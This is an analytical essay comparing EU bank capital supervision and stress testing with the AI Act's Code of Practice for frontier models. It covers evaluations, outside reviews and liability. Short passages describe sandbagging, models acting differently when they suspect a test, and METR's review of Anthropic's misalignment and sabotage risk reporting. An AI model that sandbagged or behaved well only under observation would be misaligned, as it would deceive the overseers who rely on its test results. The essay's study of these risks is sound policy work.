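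Part of a bank's Pillar 2 requirement can relate to a specific weakness. Société Générale's *Communication des exigences prudentielles de capital applicables au 1er janvier 2027* (2026) reports a Pillar 2 requirement of 2.37%, of which 0.12 percentage points reflect the ECB's expectations about provisions for old bad loans. In the 2025 cycle, six banks had an add-on for leveraged finance (lending to companies that are already deep in debt), which averaged 0.16 percentage points, according to the ECB (2025). Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements* (2025) reports that the ECB removed add-ons for some banks after they addressed deficiencies.

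The ECB also gives each bank Pillar 2 guidance, which is extra capital that it expects the bank to hold but does not legally require. Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, reported a binding requirement of 2.55% for 2026 and guidance of 1.75%. The ECB can also issue qualitative measures, which are instructions to correct a problem, such as replacing a data system that cannot add up the bank's exposure to one borrower.

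### The results for 2026

The ECB (2026) published the latest SREP results on 19 November 2026 and kept capital requirements broadly stable. The review covered 108 banks. Their average score stayed at 2.5, with 8% of banks improving and 7% getting worse, according to il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026). The average Pillar 2 requirement in CET1 remained at 1.2%. The overall requirement for total capital in 2027 is 15.7% of risk-weighted assets, and every bank already holds more than its requirement.

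The ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks. According to trend's *EZB* (2026), a third of these measures concerned credit risk and about a quarter concerned governance. The ECB also set binding requirements for 14 banks' leverage ratios, which compare capital with total exposures without adjusting for risk.

Changes from one year to the next are usually small. The ECB raised the Pillar 2 requirement of the Dutch bank ING from 1.65% to 1.70% for 2026 (ING, 2025) and kept it there for 2027 (ING, 2026). For a bank with €300 billion of risk-weighted assets, a rise of 0.05 percentage points increases the capital requirement by €150 million. That is a large sum, but a bank that already holds far more capital than required may not have to do anything.

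The ECB's judgement shows more in the differences between banks than in the yearly changes. The Italian bank Credem has a Pillar 2 requirement of 1.4% for 2027, while Artea's was 2.55% for 2026. On €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that gap would amount to €1.15 billion of capital. However, these differences may not track risk well. The European Court of Auditors found in *EU supervision of banks' credit risk* (2023) that the ECB had not raised requirements in proportion to risk, and had tended to choose the lower end of its own ranges for the riskiest banks.

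### A binding number and a self-chosen limit

Even with those weaknesses, the SREP regularly turns a supervisor's opinion into a binding capital requirement. A bank that thinks the ECB's assessment is too harsh must still hold the capital unless it wins a review or a court case. Under the Code, the signatory writes the acceptance criteria, runs most of the tests, applies the criteria to the results and makes the decision. The process does not regularly include the nearest equivalents of a Pillar 2 requirement, which would be for the AI Office to set the tier at which a company must restrict access, or to demand a wider safety margin from a company whose past assessments had been careless.

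Defenders of the Code can reply that limits a company chooses for itself still constrain it. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria has committed not to proceed. It must describe those criteria in its Framework, and the AI Office has a copy, so the company cannot quietly ignore them when an expensive model fails to meet them. It must also justify the criteria, so a company that set its highest risk tier at the end of civilisation would not satisfy the Code. The AI Office does not have to accept the company's conclusion either, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

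This reply is right that the Code demands more than a report. If a company's tests put a model above its limit, the Code requires the company to change its plans, which could cost far more than a few hundredths of a percentage point of capital. But the company can also change the limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy for dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A signatory that did this would have to justify the change to the AI Office, which might object. However, the AI Office does not have to agree or disagree on a set schedule, as the ECB does each year, so its silence would not show whether it approved, had doubts or had lacked the time to read the document.

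There is also a reason to leave the criteria to companies. Bank supervisors can express a concern about bad loans or a weak board as an amount of capital. No comparable unit exists for the danger of a model, and an official risk tier might be out of date within months. This justifies letting companies propose criteria, but it is a weaker reason for having no regular decision on whether those criteria are good enough.

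### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The AI Office has published no reviews of Model Reports, but METR's work with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives an idea of what the Office might find. Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models and has given METR access to material it withholds from the public. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent METR a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public text to change accordingly. METR followed a similar procedure in May for a report on the risks of AI that automates research.

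Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covered the dangers of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low". The report covered the period up to 15 July, when Anthropic's most capable model was in internal use only, so it included a kind of model for which the Code requires no Model Report.

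In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined whether the evidence supported the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

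After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have overrated one of the main safeguards. This supports the Code's requirement that signatories give the AI Office unredacted documents, and it is a reason not to rely on their published summaries.

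METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because a conclusion that rests on limited capability weakens with each more capable model, even if the company's safeguards stay just as good. A bank supervisor who decided that a bank was safe only because the economy was strong, and that its risk controls were poor, could raise its capital requirement that autumn. METR could only publish its opinion. The AI Office could do more with the same findings, but it would have to build a case that Anthropic had failed in a legal duty, because the Code contains no requirement that the Office can adjust.

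### Too much process in bank supervision

Some bank supervisors think their profession already spends too much time on documents. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed out in 2025 that two-thirds of the largest American institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although the great majority met all expectations for capital and liquidity. On this view, examiners were marking down sound banks over their committees and procedures.

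Both sides of the argument cite Silicon Valley Bank. When it failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that year. The bank collapsed because its long-term bonds lost value when interest rates rose and depositors then withdrew their money within days. In the view of Bowman's side, supervisors produced findings but overlooked an obvious danger. Michael Barr, who led the review and held Bowman's post before her, concluded that supervisors identified weaknesses but were too slow to force the bank to fix them.

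The Federal Reserve has since adopted much of Bowman's view. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025) tells examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no such risk. The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings that year so that a large bank can be deficient in one of three areas, such as governance, and still count as well managed. Barr opposed the change. Weak governance can appear years before losses, and Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until shortly before it failed, so a supervisor who waits for a financial problem may act too late.

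The ECB has gone in a similar direction, though less far. In 2023 it received an outside report, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*, from Dahlgren, Himino and two other senior officials from central banks and supervisory bodies. They thought the SREP worked well overall but had become too mechanical. They wanted supervisors to use more judgement, and to rely less on capital and more on qualitative measures to get problems fixed. In 2024 the ECB announced a reform under which its teams no longer examine every risk at every bank in equal depth each year.

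Some effects appeared in the 2026 results, when the number of new qualitative measures fell by about half and 22 fewer banks received any measures than in 2025. The ECB told banks that it was giving priority to material weaknesses, with prompt follow-up and enforcement where serious ones persist. The drop could mean that supervisors have stopped writing up trivial faults, or that they are missing more. The same review found that 92% of banks had gaps in IT security or in their management of outside suppliers, so a shortage of faults does not explain the drop.

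The dispute bears on the AI tier because nearly everything in the Code is a process: a Framework, scenarios, criteria, a report and a schedule of updates. An examiner overwhelmed by a bank's paperwork can still check its capital ratio, which may show that the bank is in trouble. An AI Office official has no equivalent figure to check, even with a complete and well-written Model Report. Independent tests of the model are the closest substitute, and their value depends on how well they measure danger.

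## Model evaluations compared with bank stress tests

Model evaluations and bank stress tests are both used to estimate how much could go wrong. Banks do most of the calculations for the EU's stress test, just as AI providers run most of their own evaluations. But public authorities write the scenario that every bank must use, and the result influences how much capital the bank should hold. An AI provider chooses its own tests, and the law doesn't set a consequence in advance for any score.

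### How a signatory must test its model

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires model evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Neither the Act nor the Code of Practice supplies these protocols. The Code lists suitable methods, such as sets of questions, simulated tasks, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Signatories choose the methods that suit the model and the risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they had not thought to look for.

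Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the detailed rules in an appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The most important rules concern elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A capable model may fail a test because it refuses the request, lacks the right software tools or runs out of time. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks when testers simply ask it to, but 60% when they remove its trained refusals, connect it to hacking tools and give it more time. A signatory that relied on the 20% figure would underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A signatory's testers must therefore be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in its own risk scenarios, and must give the model the kind of tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging,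 in which a model deliberately does badly.

The testers need technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested. A doctorate or three years' work in the field can show this. The signatory has to give them enough computing power, engineers to fix faults that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they must also be able to see the model's written reasoning and internal activity. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

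The AI Office receives the relevant results in the Model Report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five samples may be enough for an official to see what a test was like, but they are far too few to check a score.

### Outside evaluators and when a company can do without them

The Code normally requires both internal and outside testing, whereas the Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, accepts either. The signatory must give outside evaluators adequate time, information and access, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. There are two exceptions to the duty to use them:

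- **The model is similar to one already judged safe enough.** It must score no higher than the earlier model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk.
- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

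The similarity exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model and would rarely cover a new flagship. It allows comparison with a model released before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. This is a weakness, because the earlier model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

The other exception allows a company to release its model even if it finds no qualified evaluator, since few organisations can competently test for risks such as help with biological weapons. But the company itself judges who is qualified, because the Code sets criteria for evaluators but includes no register of approved ones.

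After release, the signatory must normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. These outside evaluations are a useful check on the company's own account, but they come after the decision to release.

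### A public body that runs its own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, designs and runs its own tests of advanced models. Some use cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

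OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted way in and that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show the models' capabilities without those safeguards, not what an ordinary user could make them do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

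This resembles a bank stress test much more than an evaluation under the Code does, because a public institute chose the test, ran it and published the result. But the institute has no regulation to enforce, as the drafters of the Code's safety chapter point out in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own policy when it launched the model, about two weeks before the test results came out. The results supported that rating but did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The European Commission has a legal power to evaluate models, but a signatory's release does not depend on such a test.

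### The EU-wide stress test, step by step

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, coordinates a stress test of the largest banks every two years. The 2025 test covered 64 banks from 17 countries that held 75% of EU banking assets, according to the EBA (2025).

1. **Authorities write the scenario.** The ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board jointly design a severe downturn. In the 2025 version, which the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) describes, EU output fell by 6.3% over three years and unemployment rose by 5.8 percentage points. Share prices halved in the first year, and commercial property lost 29.5% of its value over the three years.
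2. **Banks project their losses.** Each bank starts from its balance sheet at the end of 2024 and estimates how many borrowers would default, how far its investments would fall and what it would still earn. It must assume that its balance sheet stays the same, so it cannot claim that it would have sold its worst loans in time. The EBA's method also limits some of the banks' assumptions.
3. **Supervisors challenge the projections.** They check the data, the assumptions and the results. In 2025 the ECB added short visits to banks during these checks, and announced longer inspections of selected banks afterwards.
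4. **The losses reduce capital.** The 64 banks projected combined losses of €547 billion, of which €394 billion came from loans and other credit. After their income had offset part of this, their combined CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%.
5. **The EBA publishes the results for every bank.** There is no pass mark. All 64 banks stayed above the CET1 level that supervisors require of them in the scenario, although one fell short of its leverage requirement.
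6. **Supervisors use the results to set capital guidance.** The largest fall in a bank's CET1 ratio determines the level of its non-binding Pillar 2 guidance, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025).

The test can also affect binding requirements. If a bank's data or methods are poor, the ECB considers this in the SREP when it judges how well the bank manages risk, which influences the Pillar 2 requirement. The ECB also tested 45 medium-sized banks outside the EBA's sample. Together with the 51 large euro-area banks in that sample, they projected losses of €628 billion and a fall in their CET1 capital ratio of 4 percentage points to 12.0%, according to Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock*.

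### The Federal Reserve's models and its binding buffer

In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to calculate banks' losses under stress. It tests banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, and the result normally sets each group's stress capital buffer, a binding requirement. *Paradoxical stress test results* (Berges and Morales, 2025) reports that the 2025 test projected losses of $550 billion and a fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio from 13.4% to 11.6%. New capital requirements took effect in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed releases individual capital requirements for large banks*, 2025).

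The 2026 test covered 32 banks. regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes a scenario with 10% unemployment and a fall of about 30% in house prices. Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) reports that capital declined less than in any year since a 2020 reform of the tests. But the results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account.

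In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to make lasting changes to its stress tests, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Every year it will invite comments on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

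Bowman argues that openness will give the public more assurance that requirements reflect the risks banks take. Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, expects them to weaken the tests significantly and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. His proposal would make the American test more like an AI evaluation, which can expose a problem but carries no capital requirement.

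| Test | Who chooses it | Who runs it | What the result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under the Code | The signatory | The signatory, normally with outside evaluators too | The signatory applies its own risk limits |
| UK cyber range | AISI | AISI | No legal consequence |
| EU-wide stress test | Public authorities | Banks, with supervisors checking | Mainly non-binding capital guidance |
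| US stress test | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve | Normally a binding capital buffer |

### A bank that falls from 15% to 11%

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €15 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 15%. In the scenario it loses €9 billion on loans and investments and earns €5 billion from its other business. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, it ends with €11 billion of capital and a ratio of 11%.

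In the EU, the fall of 4 percentage points would be the starting point for the bank's capital guidance. In the United States, the Federal Reserve would add a year of planned dividends, say 0.5% of risk-weighted assets:

stress capital buffer = (15% − 11%) + 0.5% = 4.5%

The bank would need this on top of the 4.5% minimum, or 9% in total before any surcharge for its size. Below 9%, it would face limits on dividends and bonuses. Under the new averaging rule, if the following year's test showed a fall of only 2 percentage points, the Federal Reserve would use 3 points instead.

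This calculation works because capital is both the measure of the damage and the remedy for it. A loss of €1 billion removes €1 billion of capital, whether it comes from mortgages or shares, and the bank can repair the damage by raising the same amount. A supervisor can compare every bank directly within one exercise, but comparisons across jurisdictions are less exact because each uses its own scenario. Alvarez & Marsal's *2025 EBA Stress Test* (2025) put the average fall in capital ratios at about 3.0 percentage points in the EU, against 1.8 in the latest American test and 3.4 in the British one.

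Three organisations' results for GPT-6 Astra show why nothing similar is possible for AI models. The model beat AISI's hardest network in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in a different test the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, and solved none at the top level. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra under its own framework.

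All three results point to a very capable model, but nobody can average a 39% success rate, 11 successful attacks and a risk tier. None of them gives the expected damage, which also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. Nor can anyone add a cyber score to a biological-weapons score to get the model's total risk, or simply subtract the effect of safeguards. Even if a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a patient attacker may keep trying until one gets through.

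In one respect, an AI evaluation is stronger evidence than a stress test. The banks' €547 billion of losses are hypothetical, and the figure depends on assumptions about how borrowers and markets would behave. GPT-6.2 Astra actually broke into the network, which proves it can carry out that kind of attack under those conditions. It is harder to judge how much danger this creates elsewhere.

### Whether stress tests change what banks do

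*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) compared American banks by how much the tests affected their capital requirements. The most affected banks moved small-business credit from riskier areas to safer ones and charged more for small loans. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because banks exempt from the tests took over some of it. The tests therefore made some banks more cautious, but part of the risk moved to exempt lenders.

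A closely related European exercise gives an idea of the size of such effects. In 2011, soon after that year's stress test, the EBA told a group of large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. It selected the largest banks in each country until they made up about half of the national market, so a selected bank in a small country could be the same size as an unselected one in a large country. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) compared similar banks from the two groups. The selected banks raised their capital ratios by nearly 2 percentage points more than the others, mainly by reducing risk-weighted assets instead of raising new capital. Companies that relied heavily on the selected banks grew their assets about 4 percentage points more slowly. The study measures the effect of a capital demand more than the effect of a test, but it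 suggests that a test has drawbacks as well as benefits when money depends on the result.

The Code's evaluations are too recent for a similar study, and one would be hard to carry out while most of the evidence stays in confidential reports.

### How both kinds of test can mislead

A stress test can only find weaknesses that its scenario exposes. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU's test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test measured capital in a scenario without a government default, but Dexia ran short of funding as lenders worried about its government bonds. An AI company can similarly miss a risk if it tests its model carefully for cyberattacks but hardly at all for manipulation. Open-ended testing helps only if testers have the time and freedom to follow up what they find.

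A test can also become less informative when its contents are known in advance. If a bank can predict the scenario and the supervisor's models, it can choose assets that do well in them without becoming much safer. The EU limits this by using balance sheets from the end of December and publishing the scenario in January, when banks can no longer rearrange them for that test. In AI, published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

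Banks that run their own tests also have a reason to be optimistic, because lower projected losses can lead to lower capital guidance. The EBA compared banks' projections from 2023 with later results and found that banks tended to underestimate second-year losses from misconduct, such as fines and compensation. It sets minimum losses for some risks and, in 2025, replaced most of the banks' own projections of interest income with binding formulas. An AI company that makes little effort to elicit a model's capabilities can also get a reassuring result, but the Code has no standard formula to correct this.

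An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas testing a mortgage does not change how likely it is to default. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testers can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning or train it briefly on a task to bring out hidden abilities, but none of these methods is certain to work.

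AI tests also become obsolete faster than bank stress tests. Authorities can make a bank scenario harsher by assuming that output falls by 8% instead of 6%. AISI needed five months to produce the Zero Energy test, and its chief executive had expected the test to last much longer, according to Constantin. Two models solved it the first time AISI tested them, so the ability to get in no longer distinguishes them from a more dangerous successor.

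## Capital surcharges and the lack of a financial buffer for AI risk

G-SIBs must hold extra capital however well they do in stress tests, because their failure would harm people who have no stake in them. The AI Act also places extra obligations on providers of systemic-risk models because the models could harm outsiders, but it does not require these providers to set aside any money.

### Why the largest banks hold more

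A bank's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a bank with €50 billion of capital fails and causes €500 billion of damage to the wider economy, the shareholders lose at most €50 billion. They may therefore accept a chance of failure that is far too high for everyone else. Creditors would normally charge a risky bank higher interest, but they lend cheaply if they expect the government to rescue it.

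The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a 2015 white paper, gives this harm to others as the main reason for a surcharge. It adds that a surcharge gives banks a reason to shrink and may cancel out the cheap funding that "too big to fail" banks enjoy. The paper's method, called the expected-impact framework, starts from a simple product:

expected loss = probability of failure × damage to society if the bank fails

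The capital surcharge is meant to make a G-SIB's expected loss equal to that of a large but ordinary bank, the reference bank. Suppose the reference bank has a 0.4% chance of failing in a given year and its failure would do €100 billion of damage, so its expected loss is €400 million a year. A G-SIB whose failure would do €200 billion of damage must then have a 0.2% annual chance of failing.

To find out how much capital that takes, Federal Reserve staff looked at the profits and losses of the 50 largest American banking groups from 1987 to 2014. Large losses were rarer than small ones, and the pattern implied that each extra percentage point of capital cuts the chance of failure by about 37%. The surcharge, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is then:

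surcharge = 2.18 × ln(damage from the G-SIB ÷ damage from the reference bank)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bank that would do twice the damage needs a surcharge of 2.18 × 0.69, or about 1.5%, and one that would do four times the damage needs about 3%. The staff used banks' G-SIB scores to measure damage and assumed that twice the score means twice the damage. They thought damage probably rises faster than the score, which would make the formula's surcharges too low.

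The surcharge depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. JPMorgan Chase, which had an estimated score of 473 at the time, would face a surcharge of 2.8% if the reference bank scored exactly 130, the G-SIB cut-off. The surcharge rises to 4.9% if the reference is the highest-scoring American bank below the cut-off, which scored 51, and to 11% if it is a typical bank with $50 billion in assets. The paper treats all three as plausible reference banks, and Federal Reserve staff acknowledged that every available method is highly sensitive to its assumptions. The formula is useful, but someone still has to decide how much risk from a giant bank is acceptable.

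### From a score to €12 billion

The international schedule is simpler than the formula and has five buckets, which *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) sets out. The list of banks for 2026 came out on 25 November, and *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket.

| G-SIB score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
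| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Société Générale |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including BNP Paribas and HSBC |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The last step is larger than the others, to discourage banks from growing into the empty bucket.

A bank in the 1.5% bucket with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra €12 billion:

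€800 billion × 1.5% = €12 billion

The bank must meet the surcharge in CET1 capital, but it can lend the money out. If it uses any of this buffer, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses, as with the American stress capital buffer. BNP Paribas moved from the 1.5% to the 2.0% bucket this year. For the bank in the example, the same move would raise the surcharge to €16 billion.

### Debt that absorbs losses

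G-SIBs must also meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which is capital plus debt that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares if the bank fails. The international minimum is 18% of risk-weighted assets, or €144 billion for the same bank, and the surcharge is added to that. If losses wiped out the bank's capital, the authorities could convert €40 billion of this debt into shares. The bank would then have that amount of new capital without public money, and its former creditors would own the shares.

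The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, argues that surcharges should fall because TLAC already makes a G-SIB's failure less likely and less harmful. It estimates that TLAC cuts the probability of default by 30% and the loss from failure by 10%. Together these would cut the expected loss by 37%, which would lower the surcharge by about one percentage point under the Federal Reserve's formula. The logic is sound, but the result depends on those two estimates, and there is very little experience of converting a G-SIB's debt to test them against. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in 2023, the Swiss authorities wiped out its riskiest bonds but arranged a state-backed takeover instead of converting the much larger stock of debt meant for this purpose.

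### Whether surcharges made banks safer

If surcharges change behaviour, a bank just below the threshold for a higher surcharge should hold back its growth. Migueis and Peirce tested this on 40 large banks between 2013 and 2021. Banks close to a higher surcharge had annual growth in securities held for trading or sale that was 18.7 percentage points lower. Most of the other effects were weak or disappeared when the researchers changed the method. The world's largest banks increased their total exposures by 48.5% over the period, so the surcharge did little to stop them growing.

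Other studies that Migueis and Peirce summarise are somewhat more favourable. Behn and Schramm (2021) found that banks took less risk once they were on the G-SIB list. Goel and colleagues (2022) found that higher surcharges led less profitable banks to contract, while profitable ones continued to become more systemically important. Degryse and colleagues (2023) found that banks on the list lent less to companies, but attributed most of the reduction to stricter supervision rather than the surcharge. If they are right, some of the surcharge's apparent benefit comes from supervision.

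Some of the response is cosmetic, because banks lower their scores at year-end, mainly by cutting derivatives. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to this practice. The effect on total scores is modest. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American surcharge, includes a staff estimate that averaging the data over the year would raise American banks' international scores by 2 to 3%. An increase of that size would move a bank scoring 325 up a bucket.

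American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, which counts their reliance on short-term funding from financial markets, and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The second surcharge is about twice as high on average. The weights in the second score have been fixed in dollars since 2015, so inflation and economic growth raise a bank's score even if its place in the economy stays the same. The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of these weights by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in nominal GDP. It would also change the surcharge in steps of a tenth of a point instead of half a point, so that banks gain less from staying just below a threshold.

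Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports a projected fall in the average American surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%. Bowman said on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the changes shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Linking the weights to GDP fixes a flaw, but it could lower the surcharge during a boom, when banks tend to take on the risks that later cause a crisis.

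### No money behind Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act requires no capital, insurance, financial guarantee or contribution to a compensation fund. A provider could carry out all four of its duties well and still be unable to pay for one serious accident. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must give their risk staff resources, but these are for prevention, not compensation. Fines under the Act don't go to victims either.

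The Act normally requires notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, to have liability insurance, even if they are small testing firms. It does not require this of frontier model developers.

Some proposals for AI regulators to learn from banking do not include a financial buffer. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that systemically important technology companies could be required to provide backup for critical infrastructure, make their AI explainable and undergo stress tests. It also mentions stricter corporate liability, but not capital or insurance.

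### What liability law covers

The nearest thing to a financial charge on AI risk is potential liability for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technical evidence is excessively difficult to produce, a court can presume a defect or a causal link.

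The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a factory's lost income after a cyberattack, and only individuals can claim. Claims over misuse would be harder to win. If a criminal used a model to design a weapon, the victims would have to show that the model lacked the safety the public was entitled to expect, and the provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, set up a compensation scheme.

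The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It would also have required the Commission to consider later whether insurance was necessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so in October. Claims outside the product directive now depend mainly on national law.

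The cost of safeguards also partly does the job of a capital surcharge. A signatory whose model reaches a more dangerous tier must pay for better filters and security, or give up revenue by restricting access. This cost rises with the danger, as a surcharge does, and the spending reduces the danger directly. But it sets aside no money to compensate victims if the safeguards fail.

### Whether a buffer would suit AI

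Capital surcharges work well for banks because regulators' main fear is that a bank will run out of capital. An extra €12 billion makes that less likely, but holding the same amount at an AI company would not stop anyone from using its model to attack a power grid. The money might pay for some of the damage, but the harm in the worst cases could exceed the value of any company. A fixed buffer would also be easy for Google to finance but could ruin a start-up with an equally safe model.

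The argument for some kind of financial requirement is that it would give AI companies more reason to prevent damage. Suppose a company is worth €10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will cause €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion a year. The owners can lose only the company, so their own expected loss is €10 million a year, and it makes no financial sense for them to spend more than that on prevention. Another €40 billion of capital would raise their expected loss to just €50 million. A yearly charge equal to the expected damage would be a much stronger incentive. Halving the risk would reduce the charge by €500 million, so the company would have reason to spend up to that amount to achieve it.

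The difficulty is the 1 in 1,000 figure, because AI catastrophes have no record like the 27 years of bank results from which the Federal Reserve could estimate how capital affects the chance of failure. Supporters of a charge can fairly answer that the bank surcharge is rough too, since JPMorgan's could have been 2.8% or 11%. But bank regulators at least had an estimate of how much another percentage point of capital would reduce the chance of failure, while nobody can yet say how much another €100 million of safeguards would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

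A regulator could leave probabilities out, as the G-SIB score does, and base the charge on a model's dangerous capabilities. Companies would then have a reason to test their models less thoroughly, because lower test scores would reduce their charge. A charge on training computation would be harder to avoid, but it would be the same for careful and careless companies.

Compulsory insurance would let insurers price the risk. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose it for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for a death or injury. That might be enough for a delivery robot, but it is far too little for the risks in Article 55. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes requiring cover that increases with a model's potential for harm. It would also let courts award punitive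 damages after a smaller accident if the company had risked a disaster too large to insure. These damages come closest to a charge on risk, although courts could award them only after an accident.

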